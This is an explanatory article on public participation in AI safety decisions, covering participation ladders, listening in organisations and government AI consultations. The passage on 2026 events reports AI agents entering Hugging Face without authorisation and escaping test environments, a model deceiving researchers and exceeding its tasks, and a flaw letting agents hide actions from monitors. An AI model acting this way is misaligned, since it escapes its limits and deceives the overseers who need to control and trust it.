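# Public participation in AI safety decisions: who is asked, in which languages, and whether it changes anything

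## AI safety decisions and who makes them

Public participation in AI safety decisions means any organised way for people outside a company, government or international body to contribute to its choices about the risks of artificial intelligence. It ranges from a comment form on a ministry's website to several weekends of discussion among residents chosen at random. Most of the choices concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A few companies build them, and people all over the world use them or live with the consequences.

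A few organisations began asking the public about AI in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) calls these efforts scattershot and says institutions could easily keep them separate from the decisions that mattered. Kris Rose helped build one such programme at Meta and now works at IBM, so he writes as an advocate with inside knowledge.

### The decisions at issue

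Developers decide what a model may do by writing model rules, documents such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec that describe how a model should behave, and applying them through training and filters. Small adjustments can affect many users. When OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, it found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into forbidden answers), and it changed the threshold at which the model refuses high-risk requests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's notice of the change. In *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025), Alice Siu of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab objects to how few people make such rules. She cites Meta's internal guidelines for its AI as a reminder that a small group usually decides them in private.

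Someone also has to choose which dangers to test for. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, shows three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to advance AI research. Rose's list of what worries Americans in opinion polls is quite different: jobs, mental health, misinformation, and the environment. The mismatch does not make OpenAI's categories wrong, since they are meant to cover severe harm, but they still reflect a decision about which harms get a formal danger level.

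Governments make the same kind of choice through AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain's institute spent five months building a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, and set models the task of obtaining the administrator's encrypted password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. The institute's specialists chose the scenario and tested a version of the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, on a network with no security team watching. Those choices determine what anyone can conclude from the result.

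Other decisions include whether to release a model, whether to stop training one, and what the law requires. Legislators can change the law quickly, as Colorado did when it repealed and replaced its landmark AI law. Rose cites this as evidence that policymakers are trying to catch up with the technology.

### Who decided in 2026

In July 2026 many of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, entered the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without authorisation. OpenAI wrote in August that it had immediately paused research-cluster runs in which its frontier models could execute code. It also imposed a two-week halt on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for deployment, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). As the headline indicates,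 the company was also rewriting the rules by which it would judge itself.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI responded with a longer list of precautions. It stopped training its most capable models, set teams of agents to try to escape from their restricted environments, and repaired the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began by the company's count, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

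METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system and found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review provided some external scrutiny by specialists, but OpenAI made the decision to restart.

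The shelved release followed the same pattern. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", among other things. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It was raising money at a valuation of 1.25 trillion dollars at the time, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The people weighing the risk therefore also had a large stake in the release, although this doesn't prove that money drove the decision.

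OpenAI's release decisions also affect bank customers, who had no part in making them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* warned that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders, because the capabilities OpenAI had put on open sale were comparable to those it had limited to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. OpenAI disputes part of this. It told reporters that the public version has stricter limits and that users need separate verification for its cyber functions, UNIAN reports.

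The main American government event of the autumn was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge signed on 29 September by President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, outside auditors, and an independent committee of each company's board. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the companies' instructions as to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

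At a meeting between officials and company representatives on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have their board committees meet by the same January date.

The one formal opening for wider views is the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced it on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists consumers,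 public interest groups and religious organisations among the groups it will coordinate with. At its first meeting, the force gave experts a more specific job, commissioning the president's science advisers to examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to the conservative outlet RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

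### Why involve the public

The argument from rights holds that people deserve a say in decisions that affect them. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) grounds this in democratic theory. It argues that AI now works as infrastructure, like roads and utilities, because it shapes access to loans, jobs, university places and political information, and that infrastructure should be managed collectively. A customer who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, but an applicant rejected by a bank's model cannot opt out in the same way. The argument is weaker on how much say each person should have, since a frontier model affects nearly everyone a little and some people a great deal.

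Another argument for public participation is that members of the public know things that developers do not. Mushkani and colleagues draw on Jane Jacobs, the American writer on cities who argued that planners in the mid-twentieth century ignored what residents knew about their neighbourhoods. A nurse may know how colleagues use a diagnostic tool in practice, and a speaker of a minority language may recognise an insult that a test designer would miss. Siu similarly argues that company teams working in isolation overlook questions that a mixed group of users will raise. The argument is strongest where the danger depends on how people live, and weaker for questions such as whether a model can escape from a restricted computing environment.

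Rose puts most weight on acceptance. He argues that Americans want action on AI but trust neither the federal government nor technology executives to take it, and that people more readily live with trade-offs they helped to make. His main evidence comes from Taiwan, where former digital minister Audrey Tang says new digital tools for public input and changes in official communication raised citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. That figure deserves caution because Tang led the work, and because over the same years Taiwan changed its governing party and had very few deaths in the first year of the pandemic. Acceptance is also a risky goal to pursue for its own sake. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, an essay by a researcher with projects in Malawi and the Philippines, warns that "we consulted the community" can become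 a justification for deploying a system the community no longer has any control over.

### The case against, and the replies

Critics point out that few people can judge a reinforcement-learning setup or a software exploit. Siu concedes that AI policy is complex and changes so fast that everyday views are hard to capture. She replies that organisers can teach participants, who read briefing materials, discuss them and question specialists, and in her experience come out better informed. Rose would have the public set values and priorities and experts work out how to implement them, but these roles overlap. Deciding that a model is too dangerous to release to the public requires both measuring what it can do and judging how much risk is tolerable, and a company's scale combines the two in one number.

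Speed is a harder objection. An 11-day pause leaves no time to recruit a citizens' assembly, let alone brief one. The essay from Malawi and the Philippines acknowledges this ("Democracy is slow, and crises are urgent"). It argues that organisations should separate decisions that need rapid central action from those that only look urgent to the engineers. For the September pause, that would mean leaving the emergency stop to OpenAI but asking the public beforehand what should trigger a stop and what evidence should be enough to end one.

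Some information also has to stay secret. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, while testing the company's defences, and publishing the details before a repair existed would have helped attackers. Rose accepts this objection and leaves matters such as national security to experts. A partial reply is that people can usually discuss the principle at stake without knowing the details of a flaw. For example, they can discuss whether a company should verify its fixes independently before it restarts training. The METR and Redwood review also shows that a company can give selected outsiders confidential access, though nobody has shown that this would work with a hundred ordinary residents.

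The strongest democratic objection to public participation is that elected governments already represent people. American voters chose an administration that favours self-policing, and a few hundred participants in a forum have no mandate to overrule it. The usual answer is that people vote on hundreds of issues at once, so an election result reveals little about their views on any one of them. Rose adds that nearly 8 in 10 Americans consider it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, although they agree much less on what it should do first. The objection is strong where the decision is a law and much weaker where a private company decides on its own. It has almost no force for people in other countries, who cannot vote in US elections.

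### How the methods work

In a call for comment, an agency or company publishes a draft or a list of questions and sets a deadline. Anyone may write in, and staff then read, sort and summarise the responses. Contributors can raise points the staff did not think to ask about. Well-funded organisations can send long, professionally written submissions.

In an opinion survey, researchers ask a sample of people the same questions and report the answers as percentages. Respondents answer on the spot from what they already know. Surveys are quick to run and easy to compare across countries, but respondents can only answer what the researchers ask, and many will have given the subject little thought.

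Online voting platforms such as Polis let participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Software then groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that have support across the groups. Participants need a few minutes and an internet connection, and they do not have to argue with anyone.

In a deliberative poll, organisers first survey a random sample of people. The participants then receive balanced briefing material, talk in small moderated groups, question experts with differing views, and answer the same questionnaire again. Organisers use the change between the two rounds to estimate what the wider public might think given the same chance to learn. Siu's laboratory runs these polls, and Meta has used the format.

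A citizens' assembly gives its members more time and a bigger task. Over several sessions they hear evidence, discuss it and write recommendations, which they usually vote on. Rose mentions the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI as a recent American case. Assemblies and deliberative polls are both mini-publics, meaning groups of ordinary people who are chosen by lot to resemble a population and who learn about an issue and discuss it.

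### How people get in

When participants select themselves, only people who hear of the exercise and care enough take part. An agency that receives ten thousand comments may therefore learn a great deal about the arguments people are making but very little about how common each view is.

In quota sampling, organisers decide in advance what share of participants should come from each group, such as half women and a fifth over 65. They then recruit volunteers, often from a commercial online panel, until they have filled each group. The sample matches the population on the traits used to set the quotas, but it can still differ on others, such as free time or enthusiasm for technology.

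Selection by lot draws names at random from a list that covers nearly everybody, such as postal addresses or an electoral roll. The usual margin of error strictly applies only to this method. It is about 3 percentage points either way for a simple random sample of 1,000 people (1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.031) and about 10 for an assembly of 100. An assembly therefore measures opinion poorly, but it is useful for the reasons and proposals its members produce. Most people decline the invitation, so the participants are still partly self-selected. Organisers commonly respond by drawing again from those who accept, balancing the group by age, sex, region and education, and by offering payment or childcare to people who could not otherwise come.

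### Country and language

It is hard to decide which population to sample in a public consultation about AI. A government will normally consult its own residents, and a company its users, but AI's effects cross borders. In the months before December 2026, AI agents that left their test environments attacked Australia's health ministry and portals of US government agencies, according to UNIAN. All six companies that signed the White House accord are American. People in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, mostly depend on foreign developers whom their governments have little power to regulate.

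Language further limits who takes part. A call for comment in English reaches people who can read the English used in official documents. A survey needs careful translation, or respondents in different countries will answer different questions. Deliberation needs much more, because the briefing papers, the moderators and the experts' answers all have to be available in a language that participants speak comfortably. Organisers therefore tend to group people by language, so participants hear mainly from those who share their own. Machine translation can cut the cost, but it is less dependable for low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training or testing AI models, however many people speak them.

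*To be truly participative* reports that, for a voice-based crisis-reporting system in Malawi, the cost of travel, translation and paying participants exceeded a typical AI development budget. The plan is for community councils to oversee the system's data and updates. Even when people share a language and have bus fare, gender, age and ethnicity still affect who takes part and who is listened to, according to the essay.

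## The difference between consulting and listening

A body that consults people asks for their views but keeps the whole decision and owes them no particular response, even if it asks in a language they speak. Listening requires that their views can change the decision, and that the body tells them what it did with those views and why. The two are easy to confuse at the start because both begin with a form, a survey or a meeting. American city planners were arguing about the difference in the 1960s.

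### The ladder of citizen participation

In the late 1960s the US federal government funded urban renewal, anti-poverty work and Model Cities, a programme to plan the revival of poor neighbourhoods. Officials said residents would take part. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969), who had been chief adviser on citizen participation in the Model Cities administration, sorted what happened in practice into eight rungs. She saw participation as redistributing power to people excluded from politics and the economy, so she ranked each arrangement by how much say residents had over the final plan.

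The bottom rung of Arnstein's ladder of participation is manipulation, in which officials put residents on committees to win their support. She describes a neighbourhood group that signed a proposal for a service centre costing 2 million dollars a year. Nobody told the members that the centre would only refer people to the same old agencies, or that the contractor was the mayor's brother-in-law.

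The next rung on Arnstein's ladder is therapy, in which officials treat the participants as the problem. A hospital doctor in Pennsylvania sent a father home with his seriously ill baby, who died that afternoon. When the father complained to the board of the local anti-poverty agency, it invited him to child-care sessions and did not investigate the hospital. Arnstein counts both therapy and the rung below it, manipulation, as non-participation.

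When officials inform residents, information flows only one way. In Providence, Rhode Island, a neighbourhood that was half black and half white was to get six small playgrounds, four of them in the white district. Black representatives questioned the split, and a city official replied with a long technical explanation. Most residents did not understand it, but they endorsed the plan.

Consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, covers attitude surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings. Arnstein accepts it as a legitimate step, but calls it a sham when officials offer nothing else, because people have no assurance that anyone will consider their ideas. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked a mostly hostile crowd for a show of hands on each part of a plan the officials had already written. One observer compared the vote on a health clinic to asking who favours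 motherhood, since few people would oppose either.

With placation, residents gain some influence. Officials may give a few hand-picked poor people seats on a board where others can outvote them, or they may let a committee advise at length but keep the right to judge whether its advice is feasible. Arnstein put the vast majority of Model Cities programmes on this rung or lower.

Residents begin to gain power at the partnership stage, where they share decisions with officials under rules that neither side can change alone. Philadelphia's residents' organisation won 5 of the 11 seats on the policy committee and more than 20,000 dollars a month to pay its own staff. City planners could not send a plan to the council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences.

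Delegated power gives residents the dominant say. In New Haven, residents demanded control because they were angry about the show-of-hands meeting and others like it. Their neighbourhood corporation obtained 11 of 21 board seats and $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant.

Citizen control, at the top, means that residents run a programme outright and outsiders must negotiate any change to its terms. A farmers' cooperative in Alabama came close, with an elected board of two poor black farmers from each of ten counties. No Model City could reach citizen control, because city councils kept final approval.

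About 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate. Arnstein concludes that people without power normally have to take it, because those who have it seldom offer it.

Arnstein's evidence also includes a case that complicates her ranking. Professional planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because they paid high prices at local shops. The residents explained that the shopkeepers gave credit and advice and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead of the education programme. This was consultation, halfway up the ladder, but it changed the plan more than many board seats did elsewhere. The ladder measures who makes the decision, so it doesn't show whether a contribution changes it.

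Arnstein also admits that neither officials nor residents form a single bloc, and that a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs. The ladder is also awkward to apply to AI. She found that partnership works best where residents have an organised base, money to pay their leaders, and technicians they can hire and fire. A neighbourhood can put these in place, but the users of a chatbot in a hundred countries have no shared organisation to which a developer could hand power. The ladder fits local systems better, such as the crisis-reporting project in Malawi with its planned community oversight.

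### Five levels and their promises

Many professionals who organise public participation use a gentler scale, the Spectrum of Public Participation. It comes from their professional body, the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2). The published version pairs each of five levels with a promise to the public (IAP2, 2018).

| Level | What the organiser sets out to do | What the organiser promises |
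|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give people balanced information about the problem and the options | To keep them informed |
| Consult | Get feedback on the analysis, the options or the decision | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the input influenced the decision |
| Involve | Work with people throughout, so as to understand and consider their concerns | To reflect those concerns in the options and report how the input influenced the decision |
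| Collaborate | Share every part of the work, including the choice of a preferred option | To build their advice into the decision as far as possible |
| Empower | Leave the final decision to the public | To carry out what the public decides |

An organiser that collects comments and never replies does not even reach the level that IAP2 calls Consult. IAP2's promise for its Collaborate level is weaker than it looks, because the organiser judges what is possible. An official who rejects every inconvenient proposal as unfeasible can claim to be collaborating while doing what Arnstein called placation.

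Landscape Partnership's *Spectrum of Public Participation* criticises the spectrum for showing participation only at its best and leaving out how organisers break their promises and what happens when they do. The ladder has the opposite bias, since it treats most official invitations as suspect. Together, they suggest comparing the level of participation an organiser advertises with the power participants end up with. Researchers have since applied the spectrum to AI consultations in three countries.

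IAP2, which launched the scheme in 1998, has been consulting its own practitioners on a revision. IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution* (2025) reports that those in Canada asked for stronger promises to the public. The most contested proposal would stop treating Inform as a level of participation and make it a duty at every level, since telling people about a decision gives them no influence over it. JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), by a consultant who took part in the discussions, reports that a working group submitted its recommendations in late July and that they still needed approval. The recommendations would require organisers to state how much influence the public has and what the decision makers commit to in return. They would also drop the word "consult", partly because it carries legal weight in many countries.

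### What counts as listening

Both schemes describe the role an organiser gives the public, but they cover less of what happens inside the organisation once comments arrive. Macnamara (2015) examined this in *Creating an 'Architecture of Listening' in Organizations*, a study of 36 government bodies, companies and non-profit organisations in Britain, the United States and Australia. He drew on 104 interviews and more than 400 documents. His research associates also sent 25 inquiries, complaints and comments through websites and social media pages to see how the organisations responded.

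Organisations spent about 80% of their communication resources on speaking, that is, distributing their own messages. Some admitted to 95%, and the lowest share was 60%. Public consultation, one of the few activities intended for listening, mostly drew responses from what Macnamara calls the "usual suspects", such as business associations, unions and lobbyists. Many consultations changed nothing in the plan or policy under discussion.

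Macnamara's *Organizational Listening in Public Communication* (2022) brings the total to 60 organisations and again reports an average of 80% for speaking. It puts listening at 5–15%, although its range of 80–95% for speaking would leave 5–20%.

Macnamara's averages do not describe organisations in general, because he deliberately chose large ones and could study only those that agreed. He mainly interviewed communication managers, who may not know what influenced a minister or a chief executive. Money is also an imperfect measure, since a television campaign costs far more than a week spent reading letters. The finding that many consultations changed nothing is more relevant, but it does not show how many should have changed something.

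Macnamara expects an organisation that claims to listen to do seven things: recognise that people have a right to be heard, acknowledge them, pay attention, interpret their words fairly, try to understand their perspective, consider what they say, and respond appropriately. He says that listening need not lead to agreement. A company that sorts ten thousand comments by theme and publishes a bar chart has acknowledged people and perhaps paid attention, but it has not shown that anyone with authority considered any of their arguments.

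Listening is difficult for large organisations. A government or multinational company may have to hear from millions of people, so *Explicating Listening* (2019) argues that it needs techniques and technologies that work at that scale. In practice, organisations delegate listening to research departments, call centres and consultation teams, and the person who decides may see only a summary of a summary. For this reason, Macnamara's eight-element "architecture of listening" includes a working link to decision-making, along with policies, skills, resources and a culture of wanting to know what people think.

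Failing to listen can cost lives. Macnamara cites the public inquiry into deaths at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust in England, which found that the trust's board had not listened enough to patients.

### Participation washing

Critics in AI research call consultation that only looks like listening "participation-washing". *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first presented in 2020 by Mona Sloane and co-authors, warns against it and distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images or correct a model's answers are doing work, often without recognition, and a developer that presents this as community involvement gains both the labour and the credit. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and co-authors see real benefits in participation but warn that companies can co-opt it, and they ask who is mainly meant to benefit.

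Residents in the 1960s also complained that surveys led to nothing. Arnstein quotes a woman who said, "Nothing ever happens with those damned questions", and added that the interviewer earned $3 an hour while her own washing went undone. Some communities had begun to demand a fee for answering.

One reply is that limited consultation still informs decisions. Denver's residents had no veto or board majority, but the planners learned something they could not have worked out without consulting them.

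Giving participants more power is not always better. IAP2 holds that different levels of participation are legitimate, depending on the goals, the time and resources available, and how much people care about the decision. Arnstein herself lists arguments against community control: it may cost more, work less efficiently, help new opportunists gain power, or hand residents a programme without enough money to run it. She takes these arguments seriously, but gives equal weight to advocates' reply that everything else had failed. Macnamara wants far more listening but considers compulsory consultation largely counterproductive. He cites France's National Commission for Public Debate as an example of a type of mechanism that, he says, slows projects, raises costs, gives vocal minorities a platform and wears participants out.

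Frontier models pose a further difficulty because the participants have no mandate to control them. A hundred volunteers in control of a model that people use worldwide would be another small group, even if they were more typical of the population than the company's staff.

These replies defend an organiser that says plainly it is only collecting opinions, but not one that advertises a partnership and delivers a questionnaire. Being honest about the level of participation also doesn't fully answer Sloane and co-authors, because an honest organiser can still take valuable work from people without paying them.

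### Telling listening from consultation

Outsiders can examine the public record for signs that people had a chance to change something, even though they can rarely watch an official weigh a comment.

The easiest first step is to check from the dates whether the question was still open when the organiser asked it. Philadelphia's officials wrote an application of more than 400 pages and then called a hasty meeting to get community leaders to endorse it. Residents had no chance to propose changes until a community spokesman threatened a protest, which won them a couple of weeks to do so. A developer that asks the public a week before release how its model should give medical advice can probably still alter a filter, but it is unlikely to retrain the model. It should say which parts of the decision remain open.

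The wording of the question matters as much as its timing, because people also need room to reject the premise. The planners in Denver believed that residents lacked education, and the conversation was useful because residents could tell them they were wrong. Surveys of poor mothers at the time repeatedly found that they wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein points out that most of them did not know the other options, and might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. An AI survey has the same fault if it asks which safeguards a new product should have but gives people no way to say that the company should not build it. An open comment box helps only if staff do not dismiss such answers as off topic.

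After the decision, an organiser that listened can publish a reasoned response. Macnamara calls this closing the listening loop, which means telling people what the organisation did as a result, or why it could not do what they asked. The response should address particular proposals, not just list themes that "came up", and give a reason for accepting or rejecting each proposal in terms a contributor could dispute.

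One sign of listening is a change that can be traced to the public's input. In Philadelphia, residents wrote a substitute section on participation that replaced a weak advisory role with shared power, and the city included it word for word in its application. Few cases are as clear. To trace a change in an AI model's rules, a reader would need a draft dated before the consultation, the final text, and the comments. Wording shared by a comment and the final text suggests influence, but staff or another group may have proposed the same change earlier.

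Organisers seldom check with contributors that they have understood them correctly, though this takes little effort. Macnamara argues that in real two-way communication, the person who spoke first must be able to accept the reply or raise further points. An organiser can allow this by sending participants its draft summary before the decision makers see it. This is most useful where participants' words have passed through a translator or software.

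Some of the signs matter more than others. A body that made a decision before consulting people cannot have listened to them on that decision, however courteous its published response. Skipping the check on its summary is less conclusive, because the body may still have understood everyone.

### Listening and still saying no

One of the core values in IAP2 (2019) is a promise that the public's contribution will influence the decision. An organiser cannot honestly make that promise in its literal sense, because it cannot know in advance whether people will say anything that should change its mind, but it can promise that the decision is open to change.

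There are good reasons to refuse a proposal after considering it. Proposals may conflict, so that accepting one means rejecting another. A proposal may also be unlawful, rest on a factual mistake, or harm people who were not consulted. Suppose participants want a developer to publish every security flaw its agents find. The developer could instead offer to publish the details of each flaw once a fix exists. This would reject the request as written but act on the concern behind it, and participants could later check whether the developer kept its word.

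A refusal is more credible when the consulting body states the proposal in a form its supporters would recognise and says what evidence would have changed its answer. If a company runs ten consultations and rejects every proposal, people may fairly doubt that it was ever open to persuasion, even if it gives excellent reasons each time. Accepting a proposal is weak evidence of listening by itself, since the body may have already planned to do it.

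### Uptake and influence

Adoption rates can mislead because some public proposals might have been adopted anyway. These rates measure uptake, the share of public proposals that appear in the final decision, whatever the cause. Influence is the part of that uptake that would not have happened without the public's input.

Suppose a citizens' assembly recommends 20 measures to an AI developer, which adopts 12, an uptake of 60%. If the developer would have adopted 10 of those 12 anyway, because its engineers had already planned them or a new law required them, the assembly influenced only two decisions, or 10% of its recommendations, although the developer could truthfully announce that it had accepted most of them.

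A more awkward assembly might ask for 20 things the developer had not planned to do and get two of them. Its uptake would be only 10%, but its influence would also be 10 percentage points. Comparing the two assemblies by uptake would suggest that the first mattered six times as much.

Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without the assembly, so the figure to subtract has to be estimated. If it is between 40% and 58% in the first example, the assembly's influence is between 2 and 20 points. Researchers can narrow the range by examining earlier drafts and internal plans, or by comparing the developer with similar organisations that did not ask the public. A count of measures also treats them all as equal, although a promise to verify security fixes before restarting training may matter more than ten changes of wording. The count misses any plan that the developer quietly dropped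 because participants disliked it.

An organiser could make it easier to estimate how much a consultation changed its decision by giving an outside body a dated draft of the decision before it consults anyone. But a developer that expects the comparison could write a deliberately weak draft so that the public appears to have improved it.

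## What governments did with public comments on AI

Governments do not usually file a draft with an outside body before they invite comments, so researchers who want to know what happened to the comments must compare the published call, submissions and final policy. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) did this for the United States, Australia and Colombia in *Lost in Translation*.

### Three calls for comment

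Susan Aaronson and Michael Moreno, who work on data governance at George Washington University, asked five questions about each country: how and when the government approached the public, what background material it gave them, whether it tried to reach a broad cross-section of people, who replied, and whether it gave evidence of using the replies. They listed the respondents and grouped them by how they described themselves.

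The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on AI models with open weights, which are internal numbers that anyone can download and alter. Australia's industry department sought comments on a discussion paper about safe and responsible AI. Colombia's science ministry asked for comments on a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically and sustainably.

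| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Submissions per million inhabitants | 1.0 | 19 | 1.4 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Individuals (36% of published submissions) | Academics (57.5%) |
| Firms | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Non-profit groups | 5% | 14% | 4% |

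The rates per million assume populations of roughly 340 million, 27 million and 53 million. Aaronson and Moreno count it as a failing that less than 1% of each country's population responded. That is an odd standard, because 1% of Americans would be 3.4 million submissions. Who replied matters more than how many did, because a call for comment is not a survey.

In Colombia, 42 of the 73 respondents were academics and three came from civil society organisations. The ministry had already consulted academics and business leaders, so it mostly heard from the same kinds of people again. It had released the draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call. One respondent complained that the draft was hard to find. The ministry posted about the call on social media five days before the deadline.

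The NTIA published its call for comments in the US government's official journal, and its head, Alan Davidson, announced it at think tanks in Washington. The call contained 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Aaronson and Moreno describe the respondents as insiders. That description doesn't fit well with their own count of 241 individuals, a third of them anonymous, although people who care enough about model weights to write to a federal agency are not typical Americans.

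Australia tried harder to consult the public. Besides taking written comments for two months, the department held 11 roundtables and a virtual town hall. These drew 549 attendances in all, but the department did not reveal who came. During the same period, a public inquiry reported on Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made Australians more willing to comment.

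Their figures for Australia differ between the text and the table. The text gives 81 anonymous submissions and puts trade associations at 14.3% and government bodies at 2.69%. The table gives 47, 6.7% and 1.3%. The table is more likely to be right, since its counts add up to the 447 submissions the department published, and 81 is also the number of anonymous submissions in the United States.

### What the governments could show

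On 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period closed, Davidson told an audience that the NTIA had "listened to concerns". The agency published its report in July, and Aaronson and Moreno found nothing in it showing how the comments had influenced it.

Colombia's ministry published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. In it, the ministry wrote that citizens had improved the document, but Aaronson and Moreno found the same structure and content as in the draft, with no changes marked as coming from the public. When they asked about this, the ministry replied in May 2025 that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones, but the reply they quote does not identify any changes.

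In January 2024 the Australian government published an interim response summarising the public comments and its plans. In it, the government responded to suggestions from contributors including the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. It linked its decision to appoint a temporary expert group to design safeguards to submissions urging specialised oversight of AI. The group worked until 30 September 2024.

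Aaronson and Moreno conclude that they cannot call any of the three governments "responsive". That seems fair to the United States and Colombia but too harsh on Australia, given the evidence they present. They also say that all three consulted the public, as the IAP2 spectrum defines it. That definition includes a promise to report how public input influenced the decision, so the American and Colombian exercises arguably fell short of it.

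It is less clear that the comments caused Australia to appoint the expert group. A government that had just published a discussion paper on responsible AI might have appointed experts anyway. Published documents also won't show influence that nobody recorded, such as when an official drops a bad idea after reading a comment and never mentions why. Of the three governments, only Colombia's published a full draft of its policy first, so the researchers could not compare the text before and after in the other two cases. If a final report gives no explanation, that is weak evidence that the government ignored its contributors, although it is good evidence that the government did not answer them.

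Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in its member states, which are mostly rich countries, think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. One of the remedies they propose is using language models to analyse large numbers of comments, which Canada did within months.

### Canada's 30-day sprint

In September 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced a public consultation on its next AI strategy, along with a temporary task force of experts. The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, in place since 2019, was to continue advising ministers.

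The consultation, which the government called a "national sprint", ran from 1 to 31 October. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge, says it was the largest in its history. More than 11,300 participants gave about 64,600 answers, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). That is about 270 participants per million inhabitants, about 14 times the Australian rate for submissions. Participants answered fewer than six of the 26 questions on average.

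Three of the questions were about safe AI systems and public trust, and three were about security. Most of the others asked how Canada could do more research, adopt AI faster, attract investment or build infrastructure. One asked what support would make Canada's AI companies "own the podium". People who thought Canada should slow down could say so only when answering a question about speeding up.

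ISED knows little about who took part. It reports that 83% were individuals, but fewer than a third of participants gave an age or a location. Four said they were under 18. Of the 1,860 who named a sector, 35% worked in information technology. Only 7.6% of the participants who gave a location were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population and most of its French speakers. But ISED asked where participants' organisations were, so many individuals may have skipped the question.

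Teresa Scassa, a Canadian law professor, points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. She notes that the task force, like the public, was first given a month, but its reports did not appear until February, while the public's deadline did not change. The task force had no Black member until Black academics protested and the government added a law student. The digital rights group OpenMedia took part but told the department that the month-long consultation fell far short of being serious or inclusive.

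### How a language model sorts comments

ISED analysed the answers with a commercial survey tool and a chain of language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and staff checked the results at several stages. ISED has not published its instructions to the models, as the Canadian technology news site BetaKit noted in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. Such systems generally work in five steps, and a minority view can disappear at any of them.

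1. **Cleaning.** Software removes blank answers, duplicates and personal details. If 500 people send the same campaign letter, it may keep one copy. That preserves the argument but loses the number of people who made it.

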